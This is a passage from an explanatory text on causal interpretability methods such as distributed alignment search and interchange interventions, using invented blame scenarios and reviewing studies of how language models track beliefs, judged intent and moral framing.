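where *c* is a learned boundary and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new coordinate is *m*ᵢ times the source's value plus (1 − *m*ᵢ) times the base's value. Suppose *c* is 100. With *β* = 10, coordinate 80 takes 88 per cent of its value from the source, coordinate 100 takes half and coordinate 120 takes 12 per cent. This gradual edge lets training move the boundary in small steps. The researchers lower *β* during training, which sharpens the edge, and round every weight to 0 or 1 for the test.

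They applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, and Alpaca did so correctly 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four causal models:

- Alpaca checks whether the price is above the lower bound and stores the result.
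- Alpaca checks both bounds and stores two results.
- Alpaca computes the midpoint of the two bounds and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Alpaca stores the whole range as one value and checks the price against it at the end.

All four give the right answer for every price, so we need swaps to find out which one Alpaca follows. Suppose the base has a price of $0.50 and a range of $1.30 to $8.55, and the source has a price of $3.50 and a range of $2.00 to $7.00. If Alpaca stores the result of checking the price against the lower bound, swapping in the source's result changes the base's answer from no to yes. If it stores the range, swapping in the source's range leaves the answer at no, because $0.50 is still outside the range.

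The IIA for the two models that check bounds reached or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 per cent. For the midpoint and whole-range models, it peaked at about 72 per cent. A random rotation scored about 50 per cent for the models that check bounds and 60 per cent for the others, so even the midpoint and whole-range models scored above their baseline. An IIA of 72 per cent could look like moderate support if a researcher tested only one hypothesis. Researchers therefore need to run the same search for rival equations for blame and compare each result with that of a random rotation.

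### Changing one factor and leaving the others alone

Asking the patched model whether anyone was hurt can reveal that an intent swap also moved harm, and the same check works for every factor. For the pair at the start of this section, the answers after a clean intent swap should be as follows:

| Question | Base alone | Source alone | Base with the source's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ruth mean to hit her brother? | No | Yes | Yes |
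| Did she break his nose? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Had he agreed to spar? | No | Yes | No |

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a score. In their main example, the model reads that Paris is on the continent of, and the experimenter copies in a feature from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature holds the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. If it holds only the continent, the same swap in a sentence about the language of Paris should leave the answer as French. They measure three things:

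- **Cause** is the share of questions about the target attribute on which the model gives the source's answer.
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share of questions about the other attributes on which the model keeps the base's answer.
- **Disentangle** is the average of the two.

Neither Cause nor Iso is enough alone. Copying a whole state can change the target but will probably change everything else too, while copying nothing gives a perfect Iso and a Cause near zero. Copying nothing would therefore get a Disentangle score of about 50 per cent, a useful yardstick for their results on Llama 2 7B:

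| Method | New entities | New question templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace from a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over single units | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent a hidden state with a small number of active features. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, a variant of DAS whose loss penalizes a swap for failing to change the target attribute and for changing other attributes.

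In the table, only the methods that train on swaps beat 50 per cent by more than a point, and the best one gets about a third of the way from there to a perfect score on new templates, which suggests that separating attributes is hard. Ordinary DAS often found subspaces that affected other attributes too. For example, its subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so a researcher who chooses *k* by the target's score alone will tend to copy other attributes along with the target.

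No supervised method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues take this consistency across methods as evidence about how the model organizes information. Moral factors could be similarly hard to separate. If a language model attributes more intent to an act that turned out badly, as people do in studies of the side-effect effect, an intent swap may also move some information about harm, however well the experimenter chooses the subspace. Low isolation would then be a finding about the model, although the experimenter would first have to rule out a poor search for the subspace.

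The scores also depend on the layer. In Llama 2 7B, the Cause score for a city's country was already fairly high at layer 8, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. An experimenter who stops at the first layer where an intent swap changes the verdict may therefore pick one where intent is still mixed with the other factors.

### Which methods locate variables best

Mueller and colleagues compared methods more widely, using five tasks for finding causal variables. Besides the multiple-choice and apple tasks, they used school science questions, part of RAVEL and two-digit addition. They kept only base and source examples that the model answered correctly. The table shows their IIA results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

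| Method | Position of the correct option (science questions) | Continent of a city | Carried digit (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74% (84%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask over single units | 69% (82%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 55% (67%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Copy the whole state | 47% (72%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS had the best average on nearly every task, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that builds its features from the causal model's predictions. A mask that selects single units came fairly close, and sometimes did better at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use because they seem easier to interpret, were no better than single units. DAS is therefore a good starting point for an experimenter looking for intent, with a mask over single units as a check.

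Interchange interventions largely failed on the addition task, which tested the hypothesis that the model stores whether it has to carry a one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source carries nothing. The results were at chance in Google's Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a one at all, or that they may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A model that adds correctly need not carry as people do, and a language model could likewise agree with human moral verdicts without computing a separate value for intent.

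*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark that used non-linear functions during training located variables substantially better. This supports the idea that rotations can miss something, since a rotation can only turn the space, while a non-linear function can also bend it. A more flexible search can also more easily fit the predicted answers by accident, so held-out pairs and random-network checks matter more.

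### A real case: what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* applies the whole procedure to a character's beliefs. The researchers generated short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt tells the model that a character knows only what he or she did or saw. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If asked what Bob believes it contains, the model should answer "unknown", unless an extra sentence states that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

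The researchers ran most of the experiments on Llama 3 70B Instruct and repeated them on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. They chose these models because all three answered at least 88 per cent of the questions correctly, with and without the extra sentence. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered only 72 per cent correctly without the sentence and 31 per cent with it, so the researchers would have had little correct behavior to explain by making swaps in that model.

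The causal model is a hypothesis that the language model tracks order. It labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. At each drink, it stores the labels of the matching character and container. For a question about Carla and the cup, it looks for the drink stored with "second character" and "second container" and finds the label "second drink". It then uses this label to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these searches a lookback.

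The base is the story about Bob and Carla, with the question about Carla's cup. In the source, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob follows with a different drink. The question is the same, so the answer is "tea".

The predicted answer depends on which variable the experimenter swaps. If she swaps the drink itself, the base's answer should become "tea". If she swaps the label, which is "first drink" in the source, the model should retrieve the first drink in the base and answer "beer". That answer differs from both the base's original answer, "coffee", and the source's answer, "tea", just as "wrong" differs from both verdicts in the example with Ruth's punch.

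The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time, for 80 pairs that the model had answered correctly. The model consistently answered "beer" when they copied the state between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" in all 80 pairs when they copied it after layer 56, an IIA of 100 per cent. With 80 pairs, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. The label swap is the stronger evidence, because a copied answer can't produce "beer" when the source never mentions it.

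Both results also held when the researchers swapped a subspace instead of the whole state. To find the subspace, they collected hidden states from 500 examples, computed the main directions along which those states vary, and trained a mask on 80 pairs to select the directions that mattered, rather than using DAS. They used another 80 pairs for validation.

Working backward from the answer, they found where the model holds each value:

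| Value | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels of the characters and containers | Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 |
| The same labels, stored with the drink's own label | Drinks in the story | 33–38 |
| Label of the drink that answers the question | Last token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | Last token | After 56 |

Two of the experiments show that a swap can have no effect even when the hypothesis is correct. In one, the researchers exchanged the order labels at the character and container tokens, and the answer stayed the same, as the causal model predicted. The language model copies those labels both to the drinks and to the question, so both copies changed together and still matched. The answer switched to the other drink only when the researchers held the drink tokens fixed.

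The other experiment patched in the information that one character could see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between those ranges. The researchers reasoned that the model had by then split the information into two copies that must match. When they patched both places together, the effect lasted from layer 10 onward. If a language model likewise copies Ruth's aim from the sentence about her punch to the question about blame, patching either place alone may fail even though the verdict depends on her aim.

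### From belief to intent

Among the concepts for which researchers have tested a causal model with swaps, belief is the closest to intention. Like an intention, a belief can differ from what happened. Bob can believe something false about a cup, just as Ruth can aim at a nose and miss it. Adding the sentence about who can see whom is much like changing an intent, since it alters what a character has in mind while the drinks stay the same. Belief also affects blame, as Cushman's experiments showed.

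The likeness is weaker in the stories without the extra sentence, because a model could answer the question about Carla's belief by recalling what she poured. The label "first drink" marks a position in the story and contains nothing about anyone's mind, so swapping it shows that the model keeps track of who did what, which it would also need for factual questions. The visibility experiments are better evidence about beliefs, although their prompt includes the rule that connects seeing with believing. The researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves once it learns that one character can see the other.

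The model can find the answer "coffee" in the story, but a verdict such as "wrong" is usually not there, so the model also has to weigh intent against harm and consent. A lookup has one correct result, while the weights in an equation for blame depend on the question and the kind of act. A swap of intent could therefore move the value correctly and still lead to a verdict that is scored as wrong, because the experimenter wrote down the wrong weights.

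Another limit is that a result may not generalize to other stories. The researchers ran some of the same tests on BigToM, a set of more varied stories about beliefs. The label of the answer and the answer itself appeared in layers similar to those found with the original stories, but in markedly different subspaces. If intent behaves the same way, a subspace that DAS learns from stories about punches may have no effect in stories about needles or bicycles, even if the model handles intent in the same layers. An experimenter would have to decide whether to look for one intent variable or several related ones.

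A small change could turn the stories about drinks into a moral test. Suppose Carla fills the cup with poison, and Bob then hands it to a guest. In one version Bob could see what Carla did, and in the other he could not. The experimenter would ask whether Bob did something wrong and copy the information about visibility from the version where he could see into the version where he could not. If the model's verdict depends on what Bob believed, the verdict should become much harsher, although the text still states that he saw nothing.

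## A worked test: a causal rule of blame against a count of bad signs

A small invented example makes it possible to score an interchange test by hand. Nobody has run it on a language model, so every score below is arithmetic unless a named study reports it. The scenarios come from a template:

*Ruth's brother asked for / refused a tattoo. She aimed the needle at a practice sheet / his arm. The needle missed / pierced his arm.*

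Let *I* be 1 if Ruth aimed at his arm, *H* be 1 if the needle pierced it, and *N* be 1 if he refused, so *N* is the reverse of the consent variable *V*. Two rules compete to explain the verdicts:

- **Causal rule:** the verdict is "wrong" if he refused and Ruth either meant to injure him or did.
- **Shortcut:** the verdict is "wrong" if at least two of the three bad signs (intent, harm and refusal) are present.

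The causal rule is the equation *B* = (1 − *V*) × (2*I* + *H*) with a lower cutoff, so that any blame above 0 counts as "wrong". Consent cancels blame completely in this rule, whereas people's judgments of Sophia's surgery are less clear-cut. The shortcut treats a refusal as just one more bad sign. The table shows all eight scenarios, where *A* means "*I* or *H*".

| Scenario | *I* | *H* | *N* | *A* | Causal rule | Count of signs |
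|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Practice after a refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Slip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Slip after a refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| Miss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Miss after a refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| Tattoo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | acceptable | **wrong** |
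| Forced tattoo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong | wrong |

The rules agree on seven scenarios and differ only on the tattoo, an intended, actual injury that the injured person asked for. An experimenter whose scenarios include no consensual injuries can't tell from the verdicts which rule a model follows.

She could ask the model about the tattoo. A model that calls it wrong doesn't follow the causal rule. An answer of "acceptable" is weaker evidence that it does, because the model may have learned separately that tattoos are fine and still count bad signs in less familiar cases.

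### Swapping the inner variable

The causal rule can work in two steps. It first finds *A*, whether Ruth meant to injure her brother or did, and then checks whether he refused. Suppose the experimenter thinks that the language model stores *A* at a particular location. She copies the state there from a source into a base, and the causal rule predicts:

verdict = "wrong" if *N* of the base is 1 and *A* of the source is 1

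Eight bases and eight sources make 64 ordered pairs, including those in which a scenario is its own source. The swap should change the verdict in only 12 of them, and these are the informative pairs. In 32 pairs the base has consent, so the verdict is "acceptable" whatever the value of *A*. In the other 32, the verdict changes only if the base and the source differ in *A*. This happens in six pairs where the base is the practice after a refusal and the source is one of the six scenarios where *A* is 1. It also happens in six pairs where the base is one of the three "wrong" scenarios and the source is one of the two where *A* is 0.

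A patch that does nothing therefore matches the prediction on the other 52 pairs, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81 per cent.

The informative pairs are harder to pass by accident, but they don't rule out every wrong location. Suppose the copied state contains the finished verdict instead of *A*, so that the patched model always gives the source's verdict. This matches the prediction on all 16 pairs where the source has *A* = 0, since the source's verdict and the predicted verdict are both "acceptable". When the source has *A* = 1, it matches only if the base and source have the same value of *N*, which is true of 24 pairs. The total is 40 of 64, which is worse than leaving the model unpatched. On the informative pairs, however, it matches 9 of 12.

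All three failures use the practice after a refusal as the base, with the slip, the miss or the tattoo as the source. In the tattoo scenario, *A* is 1 but Ruth's brother had asked for a tattoo. As in the hard test with Ruth's punch, both scenarios in each pair are acceptable on their own, but the swap should give "wrong". These are the exposing pairs, the only informative pairs that distinguish *A* from a finished verdict.

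Wu and colleagues give a pair of this kind for Alpaca's price checks. The answer is no for both the base and the source, but the swap should produce a yes.

### What other locations would score

A location could also hold only part of *A*, or a different factor. The table gives the number of matching pairs for six possibilities. In its last column, the source is the forced tattoo and the base is one of the four scenarios with consent, so the verdict should stay "acceptable".

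| What the patch moves | All 64 pairs | 3 exposing pairs | 9 other informative pairs | Forced tattoo into the 4 bases with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 64 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Nothing the verdict depends on | 52 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The finished verdict | 40 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Intent alone | 56 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal alone | 34 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The number of signs among intent and harm | 56 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

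The last row describes a network that follows the shortcut. It stores how many of the two signs, intent and harm, are present (0, 1 or 2), adds 1 for a refusal, and answers "wrong" if the total is at least 2. Copying that count gives the predicted verdict on every informative pair, because the base of such a pair always contains a refusal and one more sign is then enough for "wrong" under either rule. The network fails only when the base has consent and the source has both intent and harm. The copied count is then 2, so the verdict becomes "wrong" when it should stay the same.

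An experimenter who scored only informative pairs would therefore accept a counting network as a perfect match for the causal rule. Some studies use only such pairs, including *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), where the predicted output always differs from the unpatched one. This makes an effect easy to see, and the paper reports its results next to a baseline. That design works for testing whether a location matters, but ruling out a count also requires pairs where the answer should stay the same.

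The counting network would normally fail an initial behavioral check because it labels the tattoo as wrong. Researchers often drop scenarios that the model gets wrong, but doing so here would remove the only difference between the rules' verdicts. The remaining seven scenarios make 49 pairs, of which 11 are informative. The counting network would match the causal rule on 46 pairs (94 per cent), including all the informative ones. It would fail on the three pairs that copy the forced tattoo into the practice, the slip and the miss, which all have consent. These swaps recreate the dropped tattoo scenario's combination of signs inside the network, even though that scenario is no longer in the data.

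### Choosing and weighting the pairs

With random sampling, about 5 per cent of the pairs are exposing. In a sample of 50 pairs, the experimenter can expect two or three, and she has a 9 per cent chance of getting none. She then could not tell *A* from a finished verdict on the informative pairs. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial settings like these. In their addition task, swapping the carried digit between random problems leaves the predicted answer unchanged half the time, so they made half the test set from random pairs and half from pairs in which the swap must change the answer. In their test of facts about cities, they balanced the questions so that the swap should change the answer in half the cases.

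A sensible test set for Ruth would have equal numbers of each pair type in the table's last three columns. She can build as many pairs as she needs from other stories with the same structure, such as ones about piercings and haircuts. The three scores should stay separate, because a location that fails a little on every type can have the same average as one that fails completely on a single type.

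She should also balance the predicted verdicts. The causal rule predicts "acceptable" for 40 of the 64 pairs, so a patch that breaks the model and makes it always answer "acceptable" would score 63 per cent. The rule predicts each verdict for 6 of the 12 informative pairs, so the same patch would get only 6 of those right. Geiger and colleagues balanced the two answers in the same way in their training and test data for distributed alignment search (DAS).

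The idea of informative pairs comes from the earlier study of BERT and logical relations, where Geiger and colleagues called them "impactful". They took 1,000 examples that BERT answered correctly, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group within which every swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. The group had to contain at least one informative pair. Without that condition, a patch that does nothing would appear to work on six of the eight scenarios about Ruth, because it gives the predicted verdict for every swap among the six where *A* is 1. A copied verdict still gives a valid group of four, the scenarios in which her brother refused, because *A* and the verdict are always the same there and no swap can separate them.

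The same counts work for swaps of the individual factors, which the experimenter needs if she wants to know whether the model keeps intent and harm apart:

| Variable swapped | Informative pairs | Score for doing nothing | Informative pairs a copied verdict gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 12 | 81% | 9 |
| Intent | 8 | 88% | 5 |
| Harm | 8 | 88% | 5 |
| Refusal | 24 | 63% | 21 |

Each swap has exactly three exposing pairs, but their share of the informative pairs varies a lot. In the test for consent, copying the verdict gets 21 of 24 informative pairs right, so a location could score 88 per cent without holding a separate value for consent. The same location would score 63 per cent in the test for intent.

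### Swaps that carry words, and swaps along random directions

These counts cannot show whether a location stores a factor or only a cue word for it. If "on purpose" appears in every scenario where *A* is 1 and in no other, a location that stores only the phrase would match the causal rule on all 64 pairs. The experimenter needs sources that share the cue but not the factor, like the case of the rain. Another example is "Ruth's brother refused a tattoo. She chose the practice sheet on purpose. The needle missed his arm." If the location stores *A*, copying its value from this source into the practice after a refusal should leave the verdict at "acceptable".

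A patch that does nothing also passes this check, so she needs to add sources in which *A* is 1 and the phrase is absent, such as "She aimed at his arm and the needle pierced it." Patching a location that holds *A* changes the verdict only with these sources, and patching one that holds the phrase changes it only with the earlier ones.

Another control replaces the learned subspace with a random one of the same size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used this kind of control when it removed a small subspace from a model's hidden states during further training. The researchers repeated the training with a random subspace of the same shape at the same three layers, and expressed its effect as a fraction of the identified subspace's effect. A fraction near 1 would mean that the identified subspace had about the same effect as a random one.

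They describe two weaknesses of their control, and both would affect a test of blame. The first is that a random subspace captures very little of what the model uses. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random 16-dimensional subspace captures on average 0.4 per cent of the squared difference between base and source. Copying it will usually do almost nothing, so it will score close to 52 of 64, and beating it only shows that the learned subspace has some influence on the answer. A fairer control would be a random choice among directions along which the model's states actually vary. The second weakness is that the researchers drew only one random subspace. They repeated the training three times, which measures the variation in training but not the variation between random subspaces. An experimenter working with Ruth's scenarios can measure the latter with little extra computation by drawing,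 say, 100 random subspaces, since she doesn't have to retrain the model for each.

DAS searches for a subspace that gives the predicted answers, and neither kind of random subspace goes through that search. To see how much of a score the search itself can produce, she can shuffle the predicted verdicts among the training pairs and train DAS again. Geiger and colleagues did something similar in their BERT study when they subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels from that of the real probe. She can also run the search on a copy of the network with random weights. This check matters more when the search may bend the space as well as rotate it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a search can match any algorithm to any network, and it reports nearly perfect IIA in networks with random weights. The matches also held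 on new test data, so held-out pairs alone would not have revealed the problem. With a search that flexible, she could find both the causal rule and the count of signs in the same model.

### When the learned part does more than the whole

Copying the whole hidden state involves no learning, so it is a useful reference for a subspace learned by DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that learned subspaces often move the answer further than copying the whole state does. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B read a movie review and chose between "terrible" and "great". A single learned direction in the last hidden state moved the difference between the two scores three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

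Their explanation is that the effects of separate parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the score by 2 and the learned part moves it by 3, the remaining part must move it by about −1. The usual DAS loss keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training tends to select parts that move the score more than the whole state does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the subspace to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect from the learned subspace is therefore not better evidence for that subspace.

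For Ruth's scenarios, this comparison makes sense on the nine informative pairs where the predicted verdict is also the source's own. There, a subspace that makes the verdict much harsher than the source's would be suspicious. IIA would miss this excess because it records only which word scores higher, so the experimenter should also record the difference between the scores. On the three exposing pairs, the learned subspace should have a larger effect than the whole state, because the whole state from the tattoo brings its consent along with the injury, and the consent pushes the verdict back to "acceptable".

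### Reading the outcome

If the patched model gives the predicted verdict on all three types of pair, and the cue and random controls come out as they should, then the location plays the role of *A* in these scenarios. The model would also be combining *A* with consent as the causal rule does. This would count against the shortcut, because a count of bad signs gives the wrong verdict when the forced tattoo is patched into a base with consent. It wouldn't show that the model has separate values for intent and harm, since *A* is the same for a slip and a miss. Testing that requires swaps of intent and harm. Nor would it show that the model's notion of harm is like a person's, which would have to be tested on scenarios outside the template.

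If nothing changes, she learns that the copied state at that token and layer made no difference to the verdict, but not that the model lacks *A*. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a null result that is similarly hard to interpret. It used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in two versions of a model that add four-digit numbers. The researchers trained on 1,024 pairs in which the carry differed, tuned on 256 and tested on 64. Even with subspaces covering about half of the hidden state, the predicted answer appeared in only 1 of the 64 test pairs (1.6 per cent) for one version and 8 (12.5 per cent) for the other. Doing nothing would score zero, since the answer should always change, so the second result is a little better than no effect. As with the earlier addition task, the search may have missed the carry or the model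 may add without one. A good way for Ruth to tell a bad search from a missing variable is to run the same search on a variable the model must have, such as whether the needle pierced the arm, with a direct question about that fact as the output. If the search finds that variable but not *A*, the null result is stronger evidence that the model lacks *A*.

When the patched model repeats the source's verdict, the experimenter has probably patched too late, after the model has combined the factors. The scores then show a distinctive pattern, in which the model passes none of the exposing pairs, all 9 of the other informative pairs, and none of the pairs that copy the forced tattoo into a base with consent. The experimenter should try earlier layers, as the work on characters' beliefs did. If no earlier layer passes the exposing pairs, the model may go from the text to a verdict without computing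 *A* at any single place.

The swap can also change the wrong factor. Suppose the experimenter copies the state from the practice after a refusal into the tattoo. The causal rule predicts that the tattoo stays acceptable, since it has consent. If the answer becomes "wrong", the swap has probably carried over the refusal, which together with the tattoo's own injury makes a forced tattoo. Asking the model whether the brother had asked for the tattoo can confirm this. If the swap moves only intent, it succeeds with the miss as its source and fails with the slip, whose *A* comes from harm alone. That failure would be evidence that the model stores intent and harm separately rather than as the single value *A*. Separate values would also be closer to the causal models of human blame. The experimenter would then replace *A* in her causal model with the two factors and test the new version on stories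 she hasn't used.

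## Patching studies of judged intent and of moral framing

Two studies have patched the hidden states behind moral answers in real models. Each compares a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, with an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which has been trained further to carry out requests and give answers that people prefer. When a judgment appears only after this tuning, researchers can search the network for the change that produced it.

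### Judged intent before and after tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli looked in language models for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a bad side effect more intentional than a good one. They used 80 short scenarios from an earlier psychology study, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally he caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10.

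The psychology study had 283 participants, so the researchers collected 283 answers to each scenario from each model, slightly varying the randomness of the model's word choice to imitate differences between people. The repeats make each average precise, but the repeats behind each average all come from one model, so the evidence for the effect still depends on 40 scenarios of each kind.

The table shows the gap between the average ratings for bad and good side effects. The human figures come from a 2019 study in which 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios.

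| Rater | Gap before tuning | Bad side effect, tuned | Good side effect, tuned | Gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

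Every tuned model shows the effect, at about half the human size in Llama and Mistral and nearly twice the human size in Gemma 2 27B. Bill's attitude is the same whether his gadget harms or helps, so the whole gap comes from the outcome or from the words that describe it, such as "kill".

The feedback model of blame predicts this result, since in that model harm raises the intent that the judge perceives. The ratings fit equally well with the threshold explanation, in which the outcome changes only how readily someone uses the word "intentionally". Asking the language model whether Bill wanted the babies to die would help distinguish the two explanations.

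Either way, an experimenter who looks for an intent value in these models by asking whether an act was intentional will probably find one that partly reflects the outcome. A ceiling effect is also possible, because Gemma 2 9B already rates bad side effects at 9.92, and copying in a deliberate intent could hardly raise that rating.

The lack of a gap before tuning is harder to interpret. The pretrained models' averages lie between 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of side effect, which is roughly what a model would produce if its answers did not depend on the story. Tuning may have taught the models to attribute more intent to harmful acts, or only to answer the question. A few control scenarios with obvious answers, such as a man who aims at his victim and shoots her, would show whether the pretrained models can use the scale.

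### A patch between two versions of a model

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the effect from three of the tuned models. They ran each scenario through the pretrained and tuned versions, then replaced the tuned model's hidden state after one layer with the pretrained model's hidden state from the same layer. They repeated this for every layer. The smallest gap from patching any one layer was 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

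They place the effect in the middle-to-late layers, where the tuned models' average hidden states for bad and good side effects differ most. In the pretrained models, these averages hardly differ at any layer.

The patched models show a smaller gap than the pretrained models do on their own, but a patch that made a model give every scenario the same rating would also produce a gap of exactly zero. The comparison before and after patching gives only the gap, so readers can't tell whether the ratings for bad side effects fell, those for good ones rose, or both became meaningless. The researchers also chose the layer with the smallest gap on the same scenarios they used to report it, which makes the result look cleaner than it is.

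The patch also does not isolate one layer's contribution. The patched network amounts to the pretrained model's layers up to the patch, followed by the tuned model's remaining layers. If the gap disappears after a patch at layer 15, the tuning that caused it could have changed any of the first 15 layers.

*Represented but misread* (2026) includes a control that would help here. The study joined parts of pretrained and tuned models to examine how they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It also tested the joined models on factual statements that the pretrained and tuned models judge alike. If a joined model fails on these statements too, joining the parts has probably damaged it.

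The bigger difficulty for a test of blame is that both runs use the same scenario. Bill's intent, the harm and the babies' lack of consent are identical in the base and the source, so swapping any of them would change nothing in a causal model of blame. The two runs differ only in how the network was trained. The patch can therefore show that the gap depends on how tuning changed the earlier layers, but not that those layers store the outcome, the intent or any other specific information.

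Swapping the outcome requires one model and two scenarios. In the base story, an indifferent Bill releases a gadget that kills babies. In the source, he releases it to help babies, and it does. Based on the averages for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the base should score about 8. If the patch copies only the outcome, Bill becomes an indifferent man whose gadget happens to help, which should score about 6.5. If the copied state contains the source's finished answer, the rating should rise towards 10, because in the source Bill plainly meant to help. The two hypotheses predict changes in opposite directions, so even a small set of such pairs could distinguish them.

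### Framing that the model represents and framing that it uses

The second study does copy states between different texts. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an ICML workshop paper by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, examines what happens inside a model when a sympathetic or condemning retelling changes its verdict. They wrote 100 dilemmas based on the fictional series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of 400 to 900 characters. They asked the model whether the actions were justified and measured the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No".

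The main comparison is between the pretrained and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers:

| Measure | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning, best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic telling | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |

No probe was trained on any version of the dilemma it had to classify. A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by nearly 200,000, but the median shift was 6.83. The tuned model averaged −12 after the condemning version, −8 after the abstract one and 0.1 after the sympathetic one. It therefore tends to condemn the action by default, but on average it leans toward neither answer after the sympathetic version.

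Konrad and colleagues also measured the angle, in the hidden state at the last token, between the direction that separates sympathetic from condemning tellings and the direction that raises "Yes" over "No". Unrelated directions meet at about 90 degrees. The angle stayed near 90 degrees at every layer of the pretrained model but narrowed to 72 degrees at layer 25 of the tuned model. They conclude that tuning changes how the model reads out its representation of the framing, not whether the representation exists.

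The claim that the pretrained model's verdict ignores framing rests on a single question format. The reported confidence intervals imply that the shifts for individual dilemmas had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the pretrained model and 14 in the tuned one. The pretrained model's preference between "Yes" and "No" hardly changed with the framing in either direction, which would be expected if it was not answering the question. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the models that failed yes-or-no questions almost always answered correctly when choosing between options A and B. Offering two lettered options, or putting several solved examples before each dilemma, would be a fairer test of what the pretrained model can use.

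Other studies also find moral information in pretrained models. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a study of 13 open models, reports that the subspace that carries moral endorsement can be recovered before tuning. Supervised finetuning on example answers reshapes this subspace, but later training on people's preferences does not. Liga and colleagues found that tuning nearly halved the size of moral effects in two small models but hardly changed how those effects were distributed across attention heads.

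*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a gap like the one Xun found between probing and steering. A readout could predict how settled an agent was on its next action, but changing the same internal state did not reliably control the action. The researchers had no direction known to steer this model, so they could not rule out that their interventions were too weak.

### Copying one telling into another

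To test whether the tuned Gemma uses the framing, the researchers patched the hidden state at the last token at layer 20, with one telling of a dilemma as the base and the opposite telling as the source. They computed how much of the difference in verdict the patch recovered:

recovery = (patched score − base score) / (source score − base score)

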